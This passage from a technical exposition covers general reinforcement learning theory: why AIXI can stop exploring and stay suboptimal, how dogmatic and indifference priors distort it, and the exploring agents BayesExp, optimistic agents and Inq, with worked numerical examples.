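In μ, "up" now gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 1/4. Suppose the agent goes down at every step from t to 2t − 1, for example from step 1,000 to step 1,999. At the start, this run covers half of the remaining weight and the agent loses 1/4 at each step, so the gap is at least 1/8. Halfway through, at step 1,500, the rest of the run covers a quarter of the remaining weight, so the gap is at least 1/16. The gap is therefore at least 1/16 throughout the first half of the run, which makes up a quarter of the agent's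 first 2t steps. The average gap over those 2t steps is at least 1/4 × 1/16 = 1/64. If the agent made infinitely many such runs, its average gap would be at least 1/64 infinitely often. A weakly optimal agent must therefore stop making them after some step T.

The environment ν pays the same as μ until the agent completes such a run that started at or after step T. If the run lasts from step t to step 2t − 1, every "down" from step 2t on pays 1. Our agent never completes one, so its value is at most 1/2. But at any step t from T on, it could have gone down forever. It would then have received 1/4 for the first half of the remaining weight and 1 for the second half, which gives a value of

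1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/8.

The gap is at least 5/8 − 1/2 = 1/8 at every step from T on. Its average over time therefore cannot go to zero, and the agent is not weakly optimal in ν. (The reward of 1/4 for "down" is necessary here. If "down" paid nothing during the run, going down forever would be worth exactly 1/2, the same as always going up.)

Lattimore and Hutter expected the argument to extend to other discount functions with horizons that grow at least linearly, but thought the proof would be messy. According to Leike, Lattimore later proved such a generalisation in *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, showing that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal if, for some ε, the ratio H_t(ε)/t does not go to zero. The horizon can be short at times, provided it reaches some fixed fraction of the agent's age infinitely often.

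The length of exploration matters relative to the agent's age, because weak optimality permits mistakes that take up a vanishing fraction of the agent's life. At step 1,000,000, an agent with γ = 0.9 has to explore for 7 steps to cover half of its remaining discount weight. With the weights e^(−√t)/√t, which decline more slowly than geometric ones, it needs about 1,400 steps. With 1/(t(t+1)), it needs a million. If the agent explores for this long each time its age doubles, the share of time it spends exploring goes to zero under the first two discount functions, but under the third it explores all the time.

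This partly reverses the lesson from ergodic Markov decision processes, where a growing horizon helped. The weights e^(−√t)/√t are a compromise because they satisfy Hutter's condition for those environments, that γ_{t+1}/γ_t tends to 1, but their horizon still becomes negligible compared with the agent's age.

Lattimore and Hutter also consider agents that don't discount, but maximise the plain sum of their rewards in a class containing only environments where this sum never exceeds 1. All their impossibility results still hold in this setting, but their proof that a weakly optimal agent exists no longer works.

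Stochastic policies can also get around the far-sighted construction, by dividing the long run into stages. Suppose an agent considers such a run each time its age doubles, and splits the run into ten equal stages. Before each stage, it continues with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to "up" until the next doubling. At any moment, it is committed to at most the rest of the current stage, which carries less than a tenth of the remaining weight, and it takes each later "down" with probability at most 0.1. Its gap in μ is therefore at most 1/4 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.05, even in the middle of a run that it completes. If the agent slowly increases the number of stages and lowers the probability of continuing, the gap goes to zero and it can still complete infinitely many runs. This strategy only handles the environments used in the proof, whereas an agent for the universal class must also find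 rewards that require other sequences of actions.

Leike concludes from these constructions that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore infinitely often, for an entire effective horizon each time. In his example, a long path leads to a high reward, but only if the agent sets out at or after some unknown step k. An agent that follows the path and finds nothing learns that either k is later than the step at which it set out or the reward does not exist. It can never rule out a later k, so it has to keep trying. This exploration may be dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) applies the same kind of construction to events that destroy the agent.

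## Why AIXI can stay wrong forever

A deterministic agent can be weakly asymptotically optimal in the universal class if its horizon grows slowly enough. AIXI does not meet this standard, although Hutter had conjectured that it would. It eventually stops exploring, and in some environments only an agent that keeps exploring will find the best option.

### A test that costs more than it promises

The example with the two buttons shows how this happens. It is a bandit with a known arm, which pays 1/2 at every step, and an unknown arm, which always pays 1 with probability p and otherwise always pays 0. Under geometric discounting, trying the unknown arm once and then keeping to the better arm has an expected value of

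(1 − γ) · p + γ · [p · 1 + (1 − p) · 1/2].

The known arm is worth 1/2. Trying the unknown arm is therefore Bayes-optimal only if

p ≥ (1 − γ)/(2 − γ).

This threshold is 1/3 for γ = 0.5 and about 0.091 for γ = 0.9, and it falls towards zero as γ approaches 1. The agent learns nothing about the other arm by pulling the known one, so postponing the test by k steps only multiplies the expected gain or loss by γ^k. The agent therefore either tests the other arm immediately or never tests it.

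The threshold explains why the agent with γ = 0.9 tried the second button when p was 0.2 but never did when p was 0.05.

At p = 0.05, the agent is right by its own prior not to try the second arm. Suppose there are a hundred such agents, five of which have a good second arm. If they all test it, those five gain 0.5 at every step, and the other ninety-five lose 0.5 once. The total gain in value is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the total loss is 95 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 4.75, where 0.1 is the weight of the single step, so the agents do better on average without the test. Bayes-optimality concerns this average, while asymptotic optimality requires each of the five to find the good arm eventually.

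### Why AIXI stops exploring

A higher p or a growing horizon would solve the problem in this bandit, but not in the universal class. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is even weakly asymptotically optimal in that class, and he returned to the result in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). Leike's short proof assumes that the prior gives every computable environment a positive weight.

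The proof starts with an environment μ that has two actions, "stay" and "explore". "Stay" gives a reward of 1/2. If the agent explores at step t, it receives no reward for H_t(1/t) steps, whatever it does, and then has the same choice again. With γ = 0.9, this penalty lasts 44 steps at step 100 and 132 steps at step 1,000,000. The rewards after the penalty have at most 1/t of the remaining discount weight, so the value of an agent that explores at step t is at most 1/t.

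The agent doesn't know that it is in μ, but its posterior weight on μ never falls below the positive prior weight w(μ), because μ is deterministic and predicts every percept correctly. Staying forever is worth 1/2 in μ, so it is worth at least w(μ)/2 in the mixture. A Bayes-optimal agent explores only if it expects exploring to be worth at least as much as staying.

Suppose the agent explores infinitely often. Each time, it expects a value of at least w(μ)/2, but its true value is at most 1/t, which goes to zero. Its estimate would then be too high by nearly w(μ)/2 infinitely often. This is impossible because a Bayesian agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value. The agent must therefore eventually stop exploring.

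For example, if w(μ) is 2^(−20), the agent's estimate never falls below 2^(−21) when it has the choice. From step 2^22 (about four million) on, exploring is worth at most 2^(−22). Whenever the agent explores after that, it overestimates its own value by at least 2^(−22), which can happen only finitely many times.

Let t₀ be a step after the agent's last exploration has ended, and let μ′ be an environment that is identical to μ before t₀. From t₀ on, "explore" always gives reward 1 in μ′, with no penalty, and "stay" still gives 1/2. μ′ is computable because a program for it needs only the program for μ and the number t₀. If the agent breaks ties by a fixed rule, it receives the same percepts and takes the same actions in μ′ as in μ, so it stays at every step from t₀ on. Its gap is exactly 1/2 at each of those steps, and its average gap tends to 1/2, so the agent fails all three definitions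 of asymptotic optimality.

Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", because the agent at some point finds its current strategy good enough and expects too little extra reward from exploring further.

The proof requires a computable discount function, since μ has to calculate how long each penalty lasts. The title of Orseau's 2013 paper contains a similar restriction. The proof sets no limit on how fast the horizon may grow. A growing horizon helped with the two buttons because the test took only one step, but in μ the penalty gets longer as the horizon grows. With the weights 1/(t(t+1)), exploring at step 1,000 brings a penalty of 999,000 steps.

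A better prior does not help either, because it may change when the agent stops exploring, and so which environment μ′ defeats it, but some such environment always exists. How damaging this is depends on what one expects of a rational agent. The agent cannot tell μ from μ′ without incurring the penalty, and in μ it would gain nothing by doing so. The abstract of *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* grants that AIXI can be suboptimal "in a certain sense" but calls its behaviour "still the most rational one". A year later, in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents*, Orseau (2014) took the result as a sign of how hard reinforcement learning inherently is.

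### The dogmatic prior

Orseau's theorem does not establish how much AIXI explores before it stops. If AIXI explored thoroughly for a very long time, the failure might matter little. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that with some universal priors AIXI may never take an exploratory action.

Their construction works for any computable deterministic policy π, for example "always press the left button". Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture. The environment ν produces percepts exactly as ξ would, as long as the agent does what π prescribes. If the agent ever does anything else, ν gives reward 0 from that step on, forever. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. They then define a new mixture

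ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. This is a legitimate universal mixture. Because π is computable, ν belongs to the slightly larger universal class, which also contains ξ. Every environment keeps at least a fraction ε/2 of its old weight, so no weight drops to zero. (The two coefficients add up to less than 1, which the theory permits.)

Suppose the agent has followed π so far. Then ν and ξ have assigned the same probability to everything it has seen, so ν(h) = ξ(h). By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of ν is

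½ν(h) / [½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)] = 1/(1 + ε).

For ε = 0.01, this is about 0.990. It stays at that value for as long as the agent follows π, because no percept the agent receives can distinguish ν from ξ.

If the agent keeps following π, its value is V^π_ξ(h), since π has the same value in ν and ξ. If it deviates, it receives nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its value is at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099. As long as V^π_ξ(h) is above 0.01, following π is the only optimal choice.

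Suppose the left button gives a reward of 0.02 at every step and the right button gives 1. If the reward expected under ξ from the left button never falls below 0.01, the agent presses it forever and collects 2 per cent of the attainable reward. A single press of the right button would correct the agent's error, because a reward of 1 after a deviation has probability zero in ν, so the weight of ν would drop to zero at once. But the agent would take this risk only if it expected so little from π that it had almost nothing to lose.

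A bad prior does much less harm to an agent that only predicts. If a change of prior divides the weight of the true environment by 100, the bound on the predictor's total excess surprise over its infinite life rises by less than seven bits. The predictor corrects its errors because it observes the outcome at every step, whatever it predicted. AIXI never takes the actions that it believes lead to hell, so it never observes the outcomes that could correct this belief.

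The same method makes AIXI imitate almost any behaviour. For large enough k, the rewards after step k carry less than a fraction δ of the total weight. There are finitely many histories of up to k steps, and V^π_ξ is positive after each of them, so some positive ε lies below all these values. With the dogmatic prior for this ε, AIXI copies π for k steps, and its initial value differs from π's by less than δ in every environment, including incomputable ones. If the agent has a finite lifetime, then for every deterministic policy there is a universal prior under which that policy is the only optimal one.

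Leike and Hutter apply this to simple tasks. Suppose an agent must predict the next bit of a sequence and receives 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A policy that gets every third bit right earns 1/3 on average. With the dogmatic prior for this policy, AIXI also earns 1/3, which is less than the 1/2 it would get by tossing a coin. AIXI can also get stuck in any loop of a Markov decision process, or on any arm of a bandit, if the loop or arm has a positive expected reward.

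An operator could force the agent to try other actions during a training phase. This would work against the simple prior in the example with the left and right buttons, but not against dogmatic priors in general. Let π be the policy "obey the operator's orders while there are any, and afterwards always press the left button". Then π prescribes every forced action, so the training leaves the weight of ν unchanged.

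### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter's second construction makes an AIXI agent with a finite lifetime of m steps indifferent between all its actions. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The modified universal computer reads the first m bits of each program as a key, with one bit for each of the agent's first m actions. It flips each action whose key bit is 1, leaves the others unchanged, and runs the rest of the program on the result.

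All 2^m keys have equal weight, so every sequence of scrambled actions is equally likely, whatever the agent does. The mixture therefore predicts the same percepts for every policy, so all policies have the same value and are Bayes-optimal. AIXI's behaviour then depends only on how it breaks ties.

This computer is easier to dismiss as unnatural than the dogmatic one, because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and has to be built for one particular lifetime. If the agent lives longer than m steps, the theorem no longer applies.

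### Intelligence scores and Pareto optimality

These priors also undermine two other senses in which AIXI was supposed to be optimal. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to measure intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of a policy is its average initial value, weighted by a universal prior:

Υ(π) = Σ_ν w(ν) · V^π_ν.

This is the initial value of π in the Bayes mixture. AIXI therefore has the highest possible score by definition, but only if the measure and the agent use the same prior.

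AIXI can do as badly as any agent if its prior differs from the one used to score it. Some computable policies score almost as low as the worst possible policy, because a program can store that policy's actions for the first few steps in a table, and discounting makes later steps nearly irrelevant. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow such a program, bringing its score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

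We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure used to score it. Suppose that in one environment, AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. If this environment has a weight of 0.999 and the original mixture has a weight of 0.001, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Under some universal priors, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy.

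Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is entirely subjective. It can still be useful for comparing agents under an agreed prior, but their results mean that AIXI's top score is not independent evidence in AIXI's favour.

Pareto optimality does not depend on the prior. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy has at least the same initial value in every environment and a higher value in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the universal class.

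Suppose that a policy π′ has a higher value than π in some environment. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history h that both can produce. Let k be the step at which they first differ. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" for π, which first replays the percepts in h. If the agent's action at step k is the one π would take, the environment then gives a reward of 1 forever. Otherwise, it gives a reward of 0 forever.

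Both policies reach h in this environment, because both take the actions in h when they receive those percepts. From step k on, π receives reward 1 at every step and π′ receives 0. The initial value of π is therefore higher by Γ_k/Γ_1. If γ = 0.9 and the policies first differ at step 10, this difference is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. So π′ does worse than π in at least one environment and cannot be a Pareto improvement on π.

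The buddy environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs only one finite history and one action. It has finitely many states, so Pareto optimality is also trivial in much smaller classes of environments. Leike later extended the proof to stochastic policies, using a buddy environment that rewards an action π is more likely to take than π′ is.

### The search for a natural universal computer

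One reply is that nobody would choose a dogmatic prior. Perhaps some universal computers are more natural than others, and AIXI behaves sensibly with those. In the LessWrong discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, one commenter granted that there is a "fuzzy domain" of good universal priors, and another asked how to define it. Someone in the thread also suggested that even if no prior is correct for everyone, there might be a right one for a particular person, which designers could extract and build into an AI.

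In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify natural universal computers without relying on anyone's taste. He used how easily they simulate one another, which can be modeled as a random walk between computers. A step from one computer to another is more likely if the first needs only a short program, or compiler, to simulate the second. If the walk had a stationary distribution, meaning stable long-run frequencies, computers that are easy to reach from others would have high frequencies and could count as natural. Müller proved that no such distribution exists.

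One could also fix a reference computer and admit only computers close to it, meaning that each can simulate the other with a short compiler. This excludes the indifference prior if the agent lives long. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, programs for the reference computer need m extra bits on the indifferent computer, which is a million bits for a lifetime of a million steps. The dogmatic prior is much harder to exclude because the corresponding bound is log₂(1/ε), rounded up, or seven bits for ε = 0.01. In the other direction, the compiler has to describe the reference computer, π and ε, which takes few bits if π is as simple as "always press the left button". Someone would also still have to choose the reference computer.

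Compiler lengths also don't reveal the problem with a third bad prior, which Leike calls the Gödel prior. It affects AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI that runs only those programs whose claims about their own value it can prove. Leike modifies the universal computer so that it also searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, and would report an impossible value if it found one. If the axioms are consistent, it never finds one, so the modified computer produces the same outputs as the original and the original's programs need no extra bits to run on it. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove any program's claims on this computer, and AIXItl has no programs to run.

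These results don't show that the priors people would actually choose are bad. A dogmatic prior gives 99 per cent of its weight to one particular threat, and producing one would take deliberate effort with most programming languages. But a defence of AIXI would need a property that the good universal priors share and the bad ones lack. The invariance theorem makes this unnecessary for prediction because it limits the effect of changing computers to a constant, but Leike and Hutter show that no such theorem can hold for AIXI.

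### Where Bayes-optimal agents succeed

A bad prior does no lasting damage in some settings, such as sequence prediction by an agent with a horizon of 1, which cares only about the next reward. Leike and Hutter remark that such an agent is "so hedonistic" that no threat of hell can deter it. An agent with a long horizon expects about 1/3 from the policy that gets every third bit right, far more than the 0.0099 it expects from deviating. If the sequence is predictable, an agent with a horizon of 1 learns at which steps the policy is about to be wrong. At those steps it expects almost nothing from the policy, so it has nothing to lose and predicts the other bit. It then receives a reward of 1, which rules out the punishing environment.

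A short horizon doesn't help in a bandit. If the known arm gives a reward of 0.02 every time, the agent always expects 0.02 from pulling it again, which is still more than 0.0099, so it never tries another arm.

The other important case is ergodic Markov decision processes. Hutter's self-optimising theorem shows that the Bayes-optimal agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class if its horizon grows without bound. Leike points out that this agent's prior must cover only ergodic processes. An environment with a hell is not ergodic, because no action leads out of hell, so this restriction rules out the dogmatic prior's threat. AIXI's universal prior includes that threat, so AIXI can fail even if the true environment is ergodic.

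Ergodicity isn't enough if the horizon doesn't grow. The bandit with a known and an unknown arm has only one state, so it is trivially ergodic, but the agent with γ = 0.9 and p = 0.05 never finds the better arm. With a bounded horizon, a punishment can also deter the agent without lasting forever. For γ = 0.9, the first hundred steps carry more than 99.99 per cent of the weight, so a hundred steps without reward deter the agent almost as much as hell does.

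### AIXI as a relative theory

Hutter wrote in his 2005 book that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. Leike replies that no nontrivial optimality result for AIXI remains that is independent of the prior. Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting, which makes the agent exploit what it knows before it knows much. It then relies on its prior and explores too little to correct the prior's bias. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, one that depends on the choice of universal computer. One remedy is to add exploration to AIXI, but the resulting agent is no longer Bayes-optimal.

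Not everyone describes AIXI this way, and Hutter's own descriptions vary. In the abstract of his 2024 talk *ASI Safety via AIXI*, he calls it a "parameter-free theory of an optimal reinforcement learning agent". This is compatible with the description above only if "optimal" means optimal for a given prior and the universal computer doesn't count as a parameter. Ignoring the choice of universal computer is defensible for prediction, because its effect is bounded, but the dogmatic prior shows that this choice can determine an acting agent's behavior.

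Despite his theorem, Orseau still called AIXI "very important for AGI research" in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. He valued it for combining learning, planning, exploration and many other aspects of intelligence in one short definition. That is a reason to study AIXI as a model, whether or not it eventually acts optimally.

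The dependence on the prior also makes it hard to use Bayes-optimality as a standard for safe agents. In the forum discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asked why we shouldn't prefer Bayes-optimality to asymptotic optimality, since asymptotically optimal agents have to take dangerous risks. The reply was that we can say little in general about how much a Bayesian agent will explore or learn, because "it all depends on its prior".

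This dependence on the agent's own beliefs remains in newer work on universal agents. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) extend AIXI to agents that regard themselves as part of the universe they are predicting. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, so its actions can be evidence about how similar agents will act. The researchers prove that if several such agents have priors that give positive weight to the true universe, the agents converge, up to a small error, to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs. They also define a stricter equilibrium based on how similar the agents really are, but the convergence theorem is about the subjective one. A policy that is best according to an agent's beliefs can still do poorly in the true environment, as it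 does for the agent that never tries the unknown arm.

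## Agents that explore enough to become optimal

AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in the universal class because it stops exploring once exploration no longer raises its expected reward. One remedy is to make the agent explore anyway. It must explore long enough each time to find a reward at the end of a long path, but rarely enough to lose little reward in the long run. Researchers have found several ways to meet both requirements, with guarantees of different strength.

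### Random bursts

The 2011 paper that ruled out strongly optimal deterministic policies also contains a weakly optimal agent, which Lattimore and Hutter designed for geometric discounting and deterministic environments. The agent works through a fixed list of all computable deterministic environments. At each step it finds the first one that fits the whole history and takes the action that would be optimal there. At each step n it also starts, with probability 1/n, a burst of exploration in which it chooses actions at random for about log n steps.

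The true environment μ always fits the history, so the agent never moves past μ on the list. It also never moves back, so it eventually settles on some environment ν. This ν predicts everything the agent sees, but it may be wrong about actions the agent doesn't take. For example, "down" might never give a reward in ν, even though in μ it does once the agent has chosen it three times in a row.

Suppose the optimal policy for ν does badly in μ, so that its average gap does not go to zero. Then steps with a gap above some fixed size, say 0.05, keep making up a sizeable share of all steps. The probabilities 1/n at these steps add up to infinity, so the agent starts infinitely many random bursts at them. ν can undervalue the better path only by making a false prediction about it within the effective horizon, which is 29 steps for γ = 0.9. With two actions, a burst follows the better path for 29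 steps with probability 2^(−29), or about 1 in 540 million. Since there are infinitely many bursts, one eventually does so, and the agent sees a percept that rules out ν. But the agent had already settled on ν for good, so the average gap must go to zero.

The bursts have to lengthen because no fixed length is enough. Suppose every burst lasted 30 steps. "Up" gives a reward of 0.01, and "down" gives nothing at first but 1 from the 41st time in a row onward. Going down from the start is worth 0.9^40, or about 0.015, which is more than the 0.01 from "up". If an environment in which "down" never gives a reward comes earlier on the list, the agent can complete the run only when two bursts follow each other almost immediately. The chance of this at step n is on the order of 1/n², and these chances have a finite sum, so the agent may well never find the reward. Bursts of length log n eventually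 exceed any fixed length, but with natural logarithms the first 29-step bursts come only after more than a trillion steps.

The agent still spends a vanishing share of its time exploring. In the first n steps it starts about log n bursts and spends about (log n)²/2 steps in them, or 14 bursts and roughly 100 steps when n is a million. The gap is also large just before a burst, because it includes mistakes the agent is about to make. This adds at most 29 steps per burst, the length of the horizon, so exploration makes the gap large at about 500 of the first million steps. But the gap during a burst doesn't shrink with time, so the agent is only weakly optimal.

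Lattimore and Hutter note that the agent doesn't need random coin tosses. A fixed sequence that passes every computable test of randomness also works, and it makes the agent deterministic. They had more trouble with random environments, where a single percept seldom rules out a hypothesis and "the first environment that fits" no longer has a clear meaning. They expected AIXI, which weighs all environments at once, to become weakly optimal if it had a similar exploration component.

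### BayesExp and information gain

In 2013, Lattimore proved a result of this kind for BayesExp. This agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy and switches to a policy that gathers information only when there is enough left to learn.

Information gain measures how far the agent's beliefs move. If w(ν) is the weight of an environment before some stretch of experience and w′(ν) its weight afterwards, the gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

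Σ_ν w′(ν) · log [ w′(ν) / w(ν) ].

Before acting, the agent can only calculate the expected information gain, by averaging over the percepts that its mixture ξ predicts. In the example with two buttons, suppose the generous environment has weight 0.05. One press of the second button reveals whether the agent is in that environment. The gain is log₂(1/0.05), or 4.3 bits, with probability 0.05 and 0.07 bits otherwise, so the expected gain is about 0.29 bits. The first button has an expected gain of zero. An agent that maximises expected information gain therefore presses the second button at once, although the Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.9 never does.

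Information gain is a better target than surprise. A screen that shows fair coin flips produces one bit of surprise at every step, but the agent learns nothing from watching it if the coin is fair in every candidate environment. Leike remarks that such noise distracts agents that seek unpredictable percepts.

BayesExp uses a threshold ε_t that falls towards zero. At each decision point, it calculates the largest expected information gain that any policy could achieve over the next H_t(ε_t) steps. If this exceeds ε_t, the agent follows the information-seeking policy for all those steps. Otherwise, it follows the Bayes-optimal policy for one step and checks again. Aslanides sees this as an advantage over "ugly heuristics" such as ε-greedy, which takes a random action with a small fixed probability whether or not there is anything to learn.

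The expected information gain of a policy is also the posterior-weighted average divergence between each environment's predictions and those of ξ under that policy. The true environment μ is one term in this average. So if no policy has an expected gain above ε_t, the divergence between μ and ξ is at most ε_t / w(μ | h_{<t}) for every policy, including those the agent has never followed. For example, if μ has posterior weight 0.1 and the threshold is 0.001 (with natural logarithms), the divergence is at most 0.01. By Pinsker's inequality, μ and ξ then differ by at most about 0.07 in the probability of any event within the horizon. Apart from the small weight beyond the horizon, each policy's value in ξ is therefore within about 0.07 of its value in μ, and the policy that looks best in ξ is within about 0.14 of the best in μ. By contrast, AIXI has accurate predictions only for its own policy.

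The agent also must not explore too often. Its total expected information gain is at most the entropy of its prior, the average of log(1/w(ν)). If this entropy is finite, the expected number of exploration phases up to step t is at most a constant divided by ε_t, because each phase's expected gain exceeds the threshold. A phase lasts at most H_t(ε_t) steps if the horizon never shrinks as the agent ages, so exploration takes at most a constant times H_t(ε_t)/ε_t steps on average. By Lattimore's theorem, BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in every environment of its class, including random ones, if this ratio becomes negligible compared with t.

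For γ = 0.9 and the threshold ε_t = 1/√t, the ratio is about 66,000 at step 1,000,000, or 6.6 per cent of the agent's life so far, and this share keeps falling. The threshold ε_t = 1/t falls too fast, because the ratio is then larger than t. A suitable threshold exists whenever H_t(ε)/t goes to zero for every ε. If H_t(ε)/t does not go to zero for some ε, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal in the universal class. BayesExp can be deterministic, so for horizons that never shrink, these two results determine which discount functions allow a weakly optimal deterministic policy.

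None of this limits how long the agent takes to learn. Lattimore and Hutter (2014) proved such a limit in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* for a different version of BayesExp, which is given K candidate environments, one of which is the true one. The agent explores when some candidate's predictions differ from the mixture's by more than a fixed amount under the optimal policy of at least one remaining candidate. It adds up each candidate's squared prediction differences and discards a candidate whose total grows too large, which rarely happens to the true environment. Every exploration phase adds at least a minimum amount to some candidate's total, so the number of phases is limited.

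In normalised values, the number of steps with a gap above ε is, with high probability, at most of the order of K/(ε²(1 − γ)), up to logarithmic factors. For some sets of K environments, no algorithm can improve on this by more than one of those factors. The guarantee is still weak in absolute terms. With ten candidate environments, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the bound is nearly 190 million such steps. It also grows in proportion to K, so it gives no guarantee for an infinite class.

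### Optimistic agents

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) describes an agent that needs no separate exploration phases. The agent has a finite list of deterministic environments. It picks the one with the highest achievable value among those consistent with its history, and follows the optimal policy for that environment until a percept contradicts the environment. Then it chooses again.

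If the list is finite, the contradictions must end. After the last one, the agent receives exactly the rewards its chosen environment predicts. The true environment was also on the list when the agent made its choice, so these rewards are worth at least as much as the true optimum. The agent is therefore exactly optimal from some step on, even if its chosen environment is wrong about other actions. In the two-button example, the agent presses the second button first, however unlikely the generous environment is, because it uses no prior.

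The agent can make errors larger than ε only within an effective horizon before a percept contradicts one of the remaining environments. With ten environments, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, there are at most nine such contradictions, so the agent makes these errors on at most about 270 steps. It learns this fast because a single percept can eliminate a deterministic environment.

For a finite list of random environments, the agent discards a candidate when the probability it gives to the history falls below a fraction z of the highest probability that any candidate gives. With K candidates, the chance that this rule discards the true environment is at most z(K − 1). With eleven candidates and z = 0.001, the gap goes to zero with probability at least 0.99, whereas strong asymptotic optimality requires probability 1. Sunehag and Hutter extend the method to some infinite classes that finitely many environments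 can approximate to any accuracy, such as all Markov decision processes with a given number of states.

Optimism about the whole universal class can't guide a choice, because for any history and any next action, some computable environment fits the history and gives reward 1 forever after that action. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, instead let the agent start with a short list of environments and add others one at a time. The agent adds one only if the number of times its current candidates have disagreed about the value of its chosen policy is below a slowly growing budget. If the budget becomes negligible compared with t, the agent is weakly optimal in any countable class of deterministic environments. They prove this for an agent that maximizes only the next reward and explain how to extend the proof to longer horizons.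 A smaller budget leads to fewer errors later but delays adding the true environment. They couldn't prove the same result for random environments, where each new candidate may cause a very long period of disagreement.

AIXI itself also succeeds if it is optimistic enough. Its estimate of its own value becomes accurate over time, so if that estimate never falls below the true optimal value after some step, AIXI's actual value must approach the optimum. In Orseau's counterexample the estimate goes to 1/2 while the optimum is 1. Sunehag and Hutter therefore propose an agent that has several universal priors and at each step acts on the one that gives the highest value. Only one of the priors has to be optimistic at any time. This makes the agent less dependent on the choice of universal computer, but a deterministic agent still can't be strongly optimal in the universal class. In some computable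 environment, even the highest of these values must therefore repeatedly fall below the optimum.

Sunehag and Hutter consider BayesExp's exploration irrational. Suppose one option is known to return between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that explores to reduce uncertainty may try the first option, although its best case is worse than the second's worst case, while an optimistic agent never would. The objection is fair when the agent can bound its possible rewards this tightly, but it is weaker in the universal class, where untried actions rarely have a low best case.

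### Inq

Cohen and colleagues introduced the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq), the first agent known to be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if its horizon is bounded. Like BayesExp, Inq combines the Bayes-optimal policy with a search for information, but it decides at random at each step whether to explore.

Inq considers expeditions of every length. An m-step expedition is the plan for the next m steps with the highest expected information gain. At each step the agent may take the first action of a new expedition, or the action that continues one that would have begun k steps earlier. It does so with probability

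ρ(m, k) = min{ 1/(m²(m+1)), η · V_IG },

where V_IG is the information gain that the expedition was expected to bring at its start, and η is a positive constant. With the remaining probability the agent takes the Bayes-optimal action. For each length m there are up to m values of k, so expeditions of that length have a total probability of at most 1/(m(m+1)). Over all lengths these limits add up to exactly 1.

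At each step, the agent chooses a three-step expedition with probability at most 1/36. To complete the expedition by these draws, it has to choose it three times in a row, which has a probability of at most about 1 in 47,000. A strongly optimal agent has to make a fresh choice at every step, as with the runs of "down", even though this looks wasteful.

Inq explores less and less because there is only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues give an environment of complexity K(ν) a prior weight proportional to 2^(−K(ν)(1+c)), with a small positive c, so that the entropy of the prior is finite. Suppose an m-step expedition has probability ρ at some step. The agent completes it with probability at least ρ^m, and its expected information gain is at least ρ/η. The agent can therefore expect to gain at least ρ^(m+1)/η over the next m steps. Adding this up over its whole life, and allowing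 for the overlap between expeditions that start at neighbouring steps, gives

E[ Σ_t ρ_t^(m+1) ] ≤ m · η · Ent(w) / w(μ),

where Ent(w) is the entropy of the prior and the expectation is over histories in the true environment. The sum is finite with probability 1, so ρ_t goes to zero for every m.

The total probability of exploring also goes to zero. Expeditions of 100 steps or more never add more than 0.01 to it, and the shorter ones contribute finitely many terms that each go to zero. But this may take a long time. With η = 1, an entropy of 10 and a true environment of weight 2^(−20), the bound allows a three-step expedition to keep a probability above 0.01 for about 3 × 10^15 steps.

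The upper limit 1/(m²(m+1)) never changes, so ρ can go to zero only if the expected information gain does. The mixture then correctly predicts the results of every m-step course of action, by the same inequality as for BayesExp. With a bounded horizon, some fixed m covers all but a fraction ε of the remaining weight at every step. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore nearly optimal in μ, and Inq follows it throughout those m steps with a probability that goes to 1, so Inq's own gap also goes to zero.

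The theorem about deterministic policies doesn't apply to Inq, because Inq explores at random. The theorem's proof hides a reward behind three "downs" in a row after some step T, when the agent no longer makes such runs, but Inq never stops making them. Until it makes the run after T, the environment with the hidden reward fits the history as well as the one without it and keeps its posterior weight. The expected gain from testing this hypothesis and the probability of the run therefore both stay above some positive number, so Inq eventually makes the run. If no reward appears, the hypothesis loses its weight and Inq becomes less likely to make the next run. The runs still continue, because there is always another hypothesis with a later T. Inq's exploration rate depends on what remains to be learned, so it doesn't have to be chosen for runs of three, as it was for the agent that went down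 with probability t^(−1/3).

### Tests in grid-worlds

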